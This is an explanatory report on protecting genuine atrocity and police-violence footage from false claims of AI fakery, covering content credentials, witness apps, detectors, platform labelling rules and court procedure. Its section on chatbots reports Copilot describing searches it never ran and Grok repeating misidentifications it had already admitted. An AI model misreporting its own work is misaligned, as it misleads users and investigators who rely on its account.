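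Cameras that sign pictures can also fail. In August 2025 Nikon released an update that added this feature to its Z6 III, and the photographer Adam Horshack then found a security flaw in it. Nikon suspended the service and cancelled the certificates it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's notice to customers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof". Nikon had little choice, but a genuine photograph of a police beating signed by that camera would have been left with an invalid credential.

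Cancelling the certificates didn't fully work either. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that updated cameras kept signing pictures if they had not since connected to Nikon's online service. Online checkers accepted these pictures because they did not check for cancelled certificates by default.

### When the credential is missing

Most files still lack credentials, partly because few phones sign ordinary pictures by default. C2PA launched a testing programme in June 2025 and had certified 54 products from 31 companies under it by mid-May 2026. The programme covers both products that create credentials and software that reads them.

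Pictures can lose their credentials when people upload or screenshot them. C2PA addresses this with "durable" credentials, which add a hidden watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture. Software can use either to find a stored copy of the credentials. C2PA concedes that people can sometimes remove or fake a watermark, and that fingerprint matching isn't exact.

Official bodies may adopt these measures sooner than their accusers do. The US Department of Defense already displays Content Credentials on its DVIDS archive. If an army and a bystander publish conflicting pictures of the same shooting, a checker might show "Trusted" for the army's and "No Content Credentials found" for the bystander's, though neither result is evidence of who fired first.

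C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is sensible if it means looking for other evidence, but the advice groups missing credentials, which are normal, with invalid ones, which can be a sign of tampering. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* argues that a missing credential can't be enough to reject evidence that witnesses in conflict zones collect with ordinary devices.

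Ordinary readers may be less careful. In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, people seemed to draw conclusions from a missing warning label. If readers did the same with credentials, they would distrust a bystander's picture because it had none. This is a guess, since the experiment tested a different kind of label.

A newsroom can partly make up for a missing credential by checking a bystander's clip and signing the copy it publishes. C2PA allows the newsroom to attach a new credential even when the file's earlier history is incomplete. Readers can then confirm that they have the newsroom's version without learning who filmed it. They still have to trust the newsroom, and some people won't after the SalamPix fakes passed through several news agencies.

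### Apps for people who film at risk

The data that make a recording convincing can also lead soldiers to the person who made it. C2PA's implementation guidance allows a program to remove particular assertions, such as a location, but requires it to record the removal. If a newsroom blurs a bystander's face, the small preview in the camera's record may still show the face unless someone removes the preview too.

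Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella that let witnesses record, encrypt and control the identifying data attached to evidence. ProofMode saves the hash, time, location and device details separately from the picture, so a witness can publish the picture and give the supporting data only to someone she trusts. Tella is designed more for checkpoints, where phones may be searched. It encrypts recordings inside the app, keeps them out of the phone's gallery and can disguise itself as a harmless app such as a calculator.

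eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app set up by the International Bar Association, relies on a trusted institution. The witness films through the app and sends the recording, with its hash and sensor data, to secure storage, where the organisation logs who handles it. She can remain anonymous and delete the recording from her phone after sending it.

Alimardani and Rigot name no case in which one of these apps defeated an accusation of fakery, so the argument for the apps rests mainly on their design. The apps also have to be installed before anything happens, and someone who sees a beating begin will probably open the ordinary camera instead. In some places, a guard who recognises the app may treat it as a reason for arrest.

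When the network is down, witnesses can pass material directly between devices with messaging apps such as Briar. If even that is too risky, a witness could send just the 64-character hash of her video to a lawyer abroad. If she releases the video a month later and the hash matches, nobody could plausibly say that someone had made it in the meantime, though they could still say it was fake from the start. As *Synthetic Doubt* points out, a hash and a complete log of who held the file show that it hasn't changed since collection, but a wholly AI-generated file can have both.

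### Originals, preserved copies and the Berkeley Protocol

Evidence from outside the file can answer a challenge to a recording. The main guide to collecting it is the Berkeley Protocol, which the United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2022. It covers how to find, collect, preserve, analyse and present online material in human rights and criminal investigations. It is not legally binding.

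An investigator who finds a clip on social media should save the whole page along with the video, note its address and the time, and compute a hash at once. She should then work on a copy and log everyone who handles the saved file. If she can reach the uploader safely, she should also ask for the original, because messaging apps and platforms compress videos and remove data that would help date them.

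Investigators need to save footage of atrocities quickly because platforms sometimes delete it. Alimardani and Rigot recommend archives that keep copies in several places, as the Syrian Archive does, so that an attack on one server can't destroy the record. Extra copies of an upload don't corroborate it, because they all come from the same source.

WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* advises people to cross-reference content and check its source before they turn to an AI detector. An invented case shows why. A woman on a balcony films two policemen beating a man outside a pharmacy on 14 May. The clip lasts 34 seconds, and it is online by 18:05. Different accusations need different answers:

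| Accusation | Facts that would answer it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the whole clip | A shop's security camera recorded the same blows from the street | Whether one person supplied both recordings |
| Someone used AI to add the baton | The baton is in the original file, and a doctor recorded matching injuries | Whether the "original" really came straight from the phone |
| It happened abroad | Street-level and satellite images match the pharmacy and the roofline | Whether somebody staged the scene there |
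| The clip is old | It shows a shop sign that went up on 9 May | Which day between 9 and 14 May, unless shadows or weather narrow it |
| The men were actors | The number on their van appears in a police dispatch log | Whether the police will release the log |
| Activists changed the clip later | Its hash matches the one an archive computed on 14 May | Whether the clip was genuine before then |
| The man attacked the policemen first | A longer recording or several witnesses show how it began | Possibly a good deal, if nobody filmed the start |

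No detector or credential could answer the last accusation. Against a bare "probably AI", the second camera would be the most useful evidence.

Passing several checks can give false confidence if the checks are not independent. If a fake has a one in ten chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a one in a thousand chance of passing all three. But a scene staged outside the real pharmacy on a sunny May afternoon would match the map, the shadows and the weather records. Against an accusation of staging, those three checks together provide little more evidence than one. A second recording likewise adds less if its source is connected to the first, as with the two photographers at Niloofar Square, who worked for the same agencies.

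Corroboration refuted the official denials about Cameroon and Bucha, and fact-checkers used it to defend the photographs from Minab and Los Angeles. But it is slow, and it depends on what the recording shows. If the policemen had beaten the man in a windowless cell, investigators would have to rely mostly on the original file, a medical examination and people willing to testify.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

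Someone with a disputed recording may need a forensic expert, and few local newsrooms employ one. WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to fill this gap. The service is for journalists and fact-checkers, according to WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*, and also for civil society groups, according to anlen and Wojciak. The woman on the balcony would probably have to reach it through a journalist, a fact-checker or a civil society group.

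The experts analyse whether AI made or manipulated the material, but they don't rule on the events it shows. WITNESS's published cases include one with Human Rights Watch about a video from Burkina Faso that shows soldiers disembowelling a body.

WITNESS calls its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force "timely" but gives no turnaround time, so a newsroom can't count on an answer before a denial spreads. The Force is also small. GIJN reports that about 40 experts examined dozens of clips in the Force's pilot and investigated six high-impact cases in depth. WITNESS has since launched a regional version in Brazil for the October 2026 elections.

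Detection tools failed in 36 percent of cases, but the share that end without a clear answer may be lower, since the experts don't rely on tools alone. Some experts declined files whose quality was too poor, according to anlen and Wojciak. Tools were useless, for instance, on a blurry video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine.

Newsrooms are more likely to get a reliable result if they send the earliest and cleanest copy they can get. Loud music hid important traces in a recording said to be of Georgia's president. A recording attributed to Russia's president could be analyzed more reliably because it had a single speaker and no background noise. Mixing real and synthetic voices can also cause a detector to misclassify a whole recording, so a broadcaster that has added an AI voice-over to a genuine clip should submit the version without it.

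### Legal duties to mark AI output

Lawmakers have started by requiring companies to mark AI-generated content rather than authentic recordings. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains that synthetic text, images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks so that software can detect that they are AI-generated or manipulated.

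Companies whose systems were already on the market got extra time to add this marking, but that grace period has just ended, on 2 December 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) says that the rules also cover American companies whose AI output reaches users in the EU, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. An accompanying code of practice calls for several layers of marking on AI output and visible labels on deepfakes.

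Marking fakes can indirectly make genuine footage more credible. Suppose that 100 pictures are in dispute, half of them AI-made, and that software can detect a mark on 80 percent of the AI-made ones. Ruling out those 40 fakes leaves 60 unmarked pictures, of which 50, or 83 percent, are real. But people who set out to deceive will use generators that add no mark, or will remove it. If only 20 percent of the fakes are marked, 90 unmarked pictures remain and 56 percent of them are real, only slightly more than the 50 percent before checking.

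Disclosing that a video is AI-made doesn't necessarily stop it from having an effect. During Hungary's 2026 election campaign, the Fidesz party posted an AI-made video of a girl mourning a father supposedly sent to fight in Ukraine, with a caption saying it "may be an AI video". WITNESS cites it as an example of labelled content that can still shape public opinion.

The greater danger for real footage is that it gets marked as AI-generated or manipulated. Somebody can forge such a mark onto a genuine photograph, but ordinary editing will probably cause the problem far more often. The AI Act's marking requirement exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material. Brightening a dark video of a police beating would probably be exempt, but a tool that sharpens the same video and invents a policeman's hand has arguably altered it substantially. If the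 company behind the tool marks the result, the woman who filmed the beating from her balcony would need the unsharpened original to show what her phone had recorded.

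## Rules for platforms, AI developers and courts

The woman who filmed the beating from her balcony can keep her original file, but she can't control a chatbot's answers about it, whether a platform labels it as AI-made, or how a judge treats an objection to it. Companies and courts can adopt rules for these situations, but most of the proposed rules are untested, and some could harm genuine footage.

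### Letting a chatbot say "I cannot tell"

If Grok had responded that it couldn't identify the location of the Minab graves, nobody could have cited its answer as evidence that they were in Jakarta. But in Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1 percent of the posts it answered questions about, and gave a mixed verdict on another 20 percent.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, was published in May 2024 and ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even a hedged one. A chatbot can follow this rule only if it can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. A year after the document came out, ChatGPT confidently but wrongly located the sleeping National Guard soldiers in Kabul.

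Frequent abstention could also help people who deny real evidence. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians gained support just by saying that nobody can know what's true these days. A chatbot that answers "I cannot tell" to everything gives people much the same message, and they have no obvious reason to suspect it of bias. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts on which Grok had given a mixed verdict. Perplexity reached a verdict on 167 of them and rated 100 as accurate. That is only a second chatbot's opinion, but it suggests that Grok's hedging casts doubt on true posts somewhat more often than on false ones.

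Suppose people ask a chatbot about 100 genuine recordings, and it confirms 80 and calls 20 fake. If it withholds its 30 least certain verdicts, and half of those would have been wrong, it confirms 65 and calls five fake. This avoids 15 false accusations but loses 15 correct confirmations. That is probably a good trade in the first hours after a killing, because a false accusation can spread as a screenshot, while a confirmation can still come later. It is a bad trade a month later, when investigators have published their findings.

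Asked about the invented shooting at the roadblock, a chatbot could say that no independent source has confirmed or refuted the video, that the police call it fake, and that they have published no evidence for this. This would present the denial as another claim that needs support. The chatbot could also give the time of its last search, so that nobody cites the answer as current a week later. The experiments on denial did not compare an answer like this with a bare "I cannot tell", so its advantage is still a guess.

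### Search records and separate answers

Chatbots sometimes describe searches they never ran, as Copilot did with its John Smith at Saint Basil's Cathedral. The search tools are run by software that the chatbot's developer controls, so that software can log each use and display the log next to the answer. The model couldn't embellish the log because it wouldn't write it. A log might have shown that ChatGPT had read no metadata from the picture of the sleeping soldiers, and the woman who posted the screenshot might have had doubts sooner.

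Some chatbots already list the web pages they consulted, which is useful but doesn't show whether they searched for the picture itself. A full log could also mislead people, because "Reverse image search: no match" looks suspicious even though it is the normal result for a photograph taken an hour ago. GPT-5 treated a missing match as suspicious when it checked the Reuters picture from Gaza, so the log would need to explain what a missing match means.

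Chatbots and detectors should also give separate answers about whether a file is authentic and whether the event it shows happened. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, mentions a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that Israel's foreign minister shared in June 2025. Forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated, but the prison had in fact been attacked. Labeling the video "AI" without further explanation would have been correct, but it would have misled people about whether the attack happened.

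The need for two answers is growing because ordinary photo software now includes AI retouching. As a result, Alimardani points out, more and more authentic pictures carry some trace of AI. For the blaze near Erbil airport, a useful answer would have been that AI had altered this copy and that an earlier copy showed a smaller fire.

Software can often determine in seconds whether AI altered a picture, but an investigator may need weeks to establish whether the event it shows happened. A tool may therefore have to report "AI altered this picture" and "we don't know whether the event happened" together, and some people will read only the first line. In the labelling experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people trusted a true claim less when its picture carried an accurate AI label. Giving the two answers separately would make the tool's result more accurate, but people may still misunderstand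 it.

### Corrections, published instructions and audits

Grok told one user that it had misidentified Mariam Dawwas, then placed her in Yemen again the next day. Its earlier answers on X are public posts, so the company could match copies of the same photograph, add a correction to every wrong reply and notify the people who had asked. The corrections would have reached at least some of the people who accused Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation.

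Notifying users is harder in private chats because the company would have to keep a record of who asked about which picture. That record would be dangerous in a country where the police want to know who is looking at protest footage. A public list of pictures that the tool had misjudged would avoid this problem and give photographers something to link to. The company behind AI or Not revised its verdict on the burned body in 2023, but the AI Incident Database records no correction from Google or xAI for the Minab graves.

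Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions is the safeguard that companies have adopted most readily. Anthropic began publishing the instructions for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI did the same for Grok in May 2025. Anyone who looked would see an instruction to distrust a particular newspaper. But the published text may differ from the text in use, as Simon Willison found with Grok, and a model's answers can favour its owner without being instructed to.

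Outside auditors could test each chatbot's answers by asking it, in several languages, about recordings that investigators have already authenticated. The recordings would need to show killings by Cameroonian, Russian, Iranian, Israeli and American forces, and by armed groups such as Hamas, because a chatbot might be less fair about one government's abuses than another's. If a chatbot wrongly rejected 5 percent of genuine recordings when asked in English and 10 percent when asked in Persian, auditors would need about 430 recordings per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if they used the same recordings in both languages.

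Waight and colleagues have shown that comparisons across languages and governments are feasible, at least for political questions. An audit of recordings would be harder because governments would dispute which recordings belong in the set, and a company could train its model on the recordings if the auditors published them. The auditors could keep part of the set secret, but the public would then have to trust them.

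### The Haifa video and Meta's labels

The best-documented dispute about a platform's AI rules concerns a fake video. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-made video of wrecked buildings under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". It drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Meta's software queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never checked it, although the news agency AFP had debunked a very similar clip.

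The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, explained that the video had no label because Meta could automatically label AI-made content only if it was a still image with the right metadata. A video got a label only if the uploader admitted using AI or the case reached Meta's in-house policy staff. Only those staff could apply the two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", which are for material likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

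On 10 March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label. It also made seven recommendations, which unlike the ruling are not binding. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* gives the company's answers of 8 May:

| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | No further action |
| Stop relying on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation in a crisis | Work Meta already does |
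| Show Content Credentials clearly wherever they exist | Implementing in part |
| Invest in better detection of AI-made audio, video and images | Implementing in part |
| Add provenance data and invisible watermarks to everything Meta's AI tools make | Implementing in part |
| Apply the two high-risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing feasibility |

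In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, Khaled Mansour, calls the refusal to write separate rules a missed opportunity. He says that a few earlier recommendations have been under "feasibility" assessment for more than two years, but that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations since 2021 in full or in part.

These measures would help genuine footage mainly by exposing fakes, giving people less reason to doubt everything else. While it was deliberating, the Board saw people pass off AI-made material as authentic and call authentic material fabricated during the protests in Iran and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president. WITNESS had urged the Board to demand labels that explain how content was made without undermining trust in authentic evidence. Yet none of the seven recommendations deals with a genuine video that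 is wrongly labeled, or gives the person who filmed it a way to appeal.

The Board wants Meta to publish data on how its new detection tools perform, broken down by language, country and whether Meta had activated its crisis procedures. If the data included false positives, outsiders could at least see how often the tools reject genuine footage, and whether they do so more often during a war or when the footage is in Persian.

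Two of the Board's other ideas might backfire. It wants Meta to extend a fact-checker's rating to a wider range of similar videos, because small changes such as added text may have kept AFP's finding from being applied to the Haifa post. But an AI-altered copy of a real picture resembles the original, so if a fact-checker rated the sharpened still of Alex Pretti "altered", a broad matching system could put the same rating on the genuine frame. Some Board members also wanted Meta to show posts with a high-risk label to fewer people. That would limit a fake's reach, but it would make a wrong label on a real recording much more harmful.

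### X's rule on war videos

On 3 March 2026, during the Iran war, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-made, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes this as the platform's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI. The rule removed a financial reason to fake war footage, but people could still share such footage, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out. The rule also did not affect accounts that spread propaganda without being paid by X.

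Nobody outside X can tell whether the rule worked. X said it would rely on its own detection tools, Community Notes and AI metadata, but in late April Alimardani found no published data on how often it had enforced the rule. X ended the revenue-sharing programme in September. Pavithran reports in *New rules revealed* that the replacement programme pays for original posts and has stricter rules on AI and conflict.

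Detectors and notes can both be wrong, so someone who posted real footage of an airstrike could have lost income under the March rule, though the reports on the rule describe no such case. Hutchinson (2026) says in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was testing a system in November that automatically detects and tags posts that may be AI-generated. The risk to people who post real footage will grow if X adopts it. If it wrongly tagged one genuine picture in a thousand, a million genuine war pictures would produce 1,000 false tags, each with the platform's authority behind it.

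AI labels would do less damage if platforms stated what each one was based on. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* notes that a label may come from the uploader's disclosure, signed provenance data or a company's private detector. The first two are fairly good evidence that AI was used. A detector's estimate is weaker evidence, and the person who posted the picture should be able to challenge it.

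Platforms could also stop removing provenance data when people upload files. X removes it. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) checked a set of AI pictures collected from X and found no Content Credentials in any of them. If a press photographer's camera had signed a picture and the credentials survived the upload, readers could check a copy on social media against the original. Keeping all the data could expose a witness's location, however, so the platform would have to let people hide parts of it.

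### Notes that vouch for true posts

X could support real recordings by displaying Community Notes that confirm them, but its scoring program currently prevents this. If this had been possible in March 2026, contributors could have placed a note under the photograph of the Minab graves with a link to the satellite match.

X said it excluded vouching notes because raters often called them unnecessary. Wack and Warren checked this reason against the ratings from 2022. Raters gave it in 11 percent of "Not Helpful" ratings on vouching notes and 49 percent of those on critical notes, which X continued to display.

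They suggest that X test displaying vouching notes under the same standards of evidence and agreement that critical notes must meet. It would be easy to change the filter but harder to decide what a note vouches for, because a post can mislead even when its central claim is true. Of the critical notes displayed on posts that Grok rated true, 37 percent were about problems such as framing, missing context or outdated information. A note that reads "this post is true" under a real video might make a misleading caption seem credible. A more specific note, such as "This video shows Zelevet in spring 2015", would be safer.

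Supporters of a government could also organise to vouch for a staged clip or to vote down a note confirming an abuse. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that such notes can pose risks in repressive states and during conflicts, and calls for safeguards against manipulation. One such safeguard is X's requirement that raters who usually disagree must both find a note helpful, but it depends on people on both sides being able to take part freely. In a country where the police arrest people for sharing protest footage, the people who know the location best may be too afraid to rate notes.

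Professional fact-checkers can confirm claims without X's permission. Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation, answers readers' questions with a yes or no. In the data Wack and Warren used, 74 percent of its checks found the claim true. A newsroom that let readers choose which videos to check might likewise confirm many of them.

### Three stages for the International Criminal Court

Courts have to give reasons for accepting or rejecting evidence, so they can demand more than platforms can from someone who calls a recording fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court that divides the work among the party offering the recording, the party objecting to it and the judges.

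The party offering a recording should first give basic evidence of where it came from, how investigators collected and preserved it, and why it seems reliable. The party should also disclose any known use of AI, such as sharpening, and any credentials, watermarks or platform labels. How much evidence it must give depends on the recording's importance. A video of events that ten witnesses have described needs less support than the only recording of a commander giving an order.

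The objector must then give a specific reason for doubt, such as a difference between two versions, a platform label that contradicts the stated origin, or a documented detector alert about a particular face or stretch of audio. Saying that videos can be deepfaked isn't enough, and neither is a missing credential or an unsupported screenshot of a detector's score.

If the reason for doubting a recording is specific enough, the judges review the recording in proportion to its importance and the seriousness of the doubt. They might ask for a better copy or order expert evidence. They would exclude the recording only in exceptional cases. If someone relies on a detector, the judges should ask which file it examined, which version and cut-off it used, how often it is wrong on comparable material and whether anyone can repeat the result.

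The paper applies this to the case of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The court's 2017 warrant for his arrest relied partly on social media videos of executions. Nobody had to decide whether those videos were deepfakes, but an objection that execution videos can be faked would fail at the second stage. An objection that the prosecution had lost the original of a central video could get past that stage. The lack of Content Credentials would carry no weight, since nobody could have expected them in 2017.

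Under this procedure, Freddy Ñáñez would probably have to give more detail than "almost cartoonish animation" to support his statement that the American strike video was very likely AI-made. Russia's claim that a corpse in Bucha moved its arm was specific, so it would probably get a review, and the judges would then see the drop of water cross the windscreen in the full clip. People could still make false objections, but they would have to make claims that others can check.

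### Why this need not reverse the burden of proof

The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 67 also forbids any "reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal", so a rule that made the accused prove a video fake would be unlawful.

Under the proposal, the accused has to give a reason for extra review of a video, which is much less than proof. If the reason is too vague, the judges skip the extra review, but they don't declare the video authentic. The defence can still question witnesses and argue that the video deserves little weight, and the prosecution still has to prove its whole case. The same rule applies when the prosecution calls a defence video fake.

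The paper compares this with the court's existing rule on alibis. The defence must give notice if it intends to raise an alibi, but this doesn't oblige the accused to prove innocence. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an alibi is a defence and the dispute here concerns an item of evidence. The rule still shows that the court can ask the accused to explain a position without shifting the burden of proof.

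In practice, this depends on access to the evidence. A defence lawyer can't identify a problem in an original file that only the prosecution holds, so the paper proposes that judges consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague. It also warns that refusing to hear an objection unless the accused brings an expert would come close to imposing an unlawful burden. But disclosed collection notes may identify the person who filmed the recording, so investigators would need to prepare a summary that protects witnesses.

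The second stage may also filter out fewer objections than it seems to. The paper's list of acceptable reasons includes missing originals, unexplained compression and a lack of corroboration for an important item. Many genuine videos from war zones have all three problems by the time investigators receive them, so a lawyer could raise them about nearly every forwarded clip. Much would then depend on whether judges kept their review short. No chamber of the court has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind, so the proposal is untested.

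### American drafts and the Scottish rule

US lawyers disagree about whether courts need new rules. *Synthetic Doubt* cites Riana Pfefferkorn, who thinks existing tools such as expert evidence and cross-examination remain useful, and Rebecca Delfino, who wants judges to screen suspected deepfakes more actively. The Puloka ruling partly supports Pfefferkorn's view, since a Washington State court excluded AI-enhanced video without a special rule for it.

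The committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts has prepared a rule, 901(c), that is closer to Delfino's view. Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than American courts normally apply before admitting evidence. In May 2025 the committee chose to hold the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

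This draft requires more of the objector than the proposal for The Hague, under which an objector must give a reason but needs no evidence of fabrication. The stricter requirement would stop more empty objections, but it would also be harder on a poor defendant who has good grounds for suspicion and can't afford an expert. A separate draft, Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would hold machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony even when no expert presents it. A lawyer who offered only a detector score could then have to show that the detector's method was reliable and suited to the recording.

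In Scottish criminal courts, one witness's testimony can't prove a crucial fact without support from a second, independent source. Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, applied this idea to AI detectors in an experiment that treated a picture as AI-made only if several tools agreed. Scottish courts have not adopted this as a rule for detectors.

He ran four detectors and OpenAI's check for SynthID watermarks on 200 real photographs and 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. At least one of the five tools flagged 28 percent of the real photographs, which shows how easily someone can get a false accusation by trying one tool after another. Requiring two tools to agree cut that figure to 2 percent, while the share of AI pictures caught fell only from 98 to 91.5 percent. Requiring three cut it to zero, but caught only 69 percent of the AI pictures. A flag from at least one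 tool multiplied the odds that a picture was AI-made by 3.5, and agreement between two multiplied them by about 46.

Such a rule would have helped in October 2023, when AI or Not labelled the photograph of the burned body AI-generated and four other detectors did not. Under the rule, a screenshot of one detector's result would not have counted as evidence.

However, the tools' mistakes were not fully independent. In a larger test with 2,000 real photographs and three detectors, one tool wrongly flagged 336 photographs and another flagged 110. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have wrongly flagged about 18 of the same photographs. At least two of the three tools wrongly flagged 33, and the third tool made only one mistake, so it explains almost none of the difference. The real photographs were Flickr uploads from 2004 to 2014, and shared mistakes are probably more common with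 compressed war footage.

Requiring several detectors to agree may not be the best way to reduce false positives. The commercial detector Hive, used by itself, flagged none of the 200 real photographs and caught 84 percent of the AI pictures. Ali also leaves open whether a single detector with a stricter cut-off would do as well as several that have to agree. Two programs that examine the same damaged file are also a poor substitute for the two sources Scottish law requires. A doctor's record of the man's injuries or footage from a second camera across the street would corroborate the woman's video from the balcony much better.
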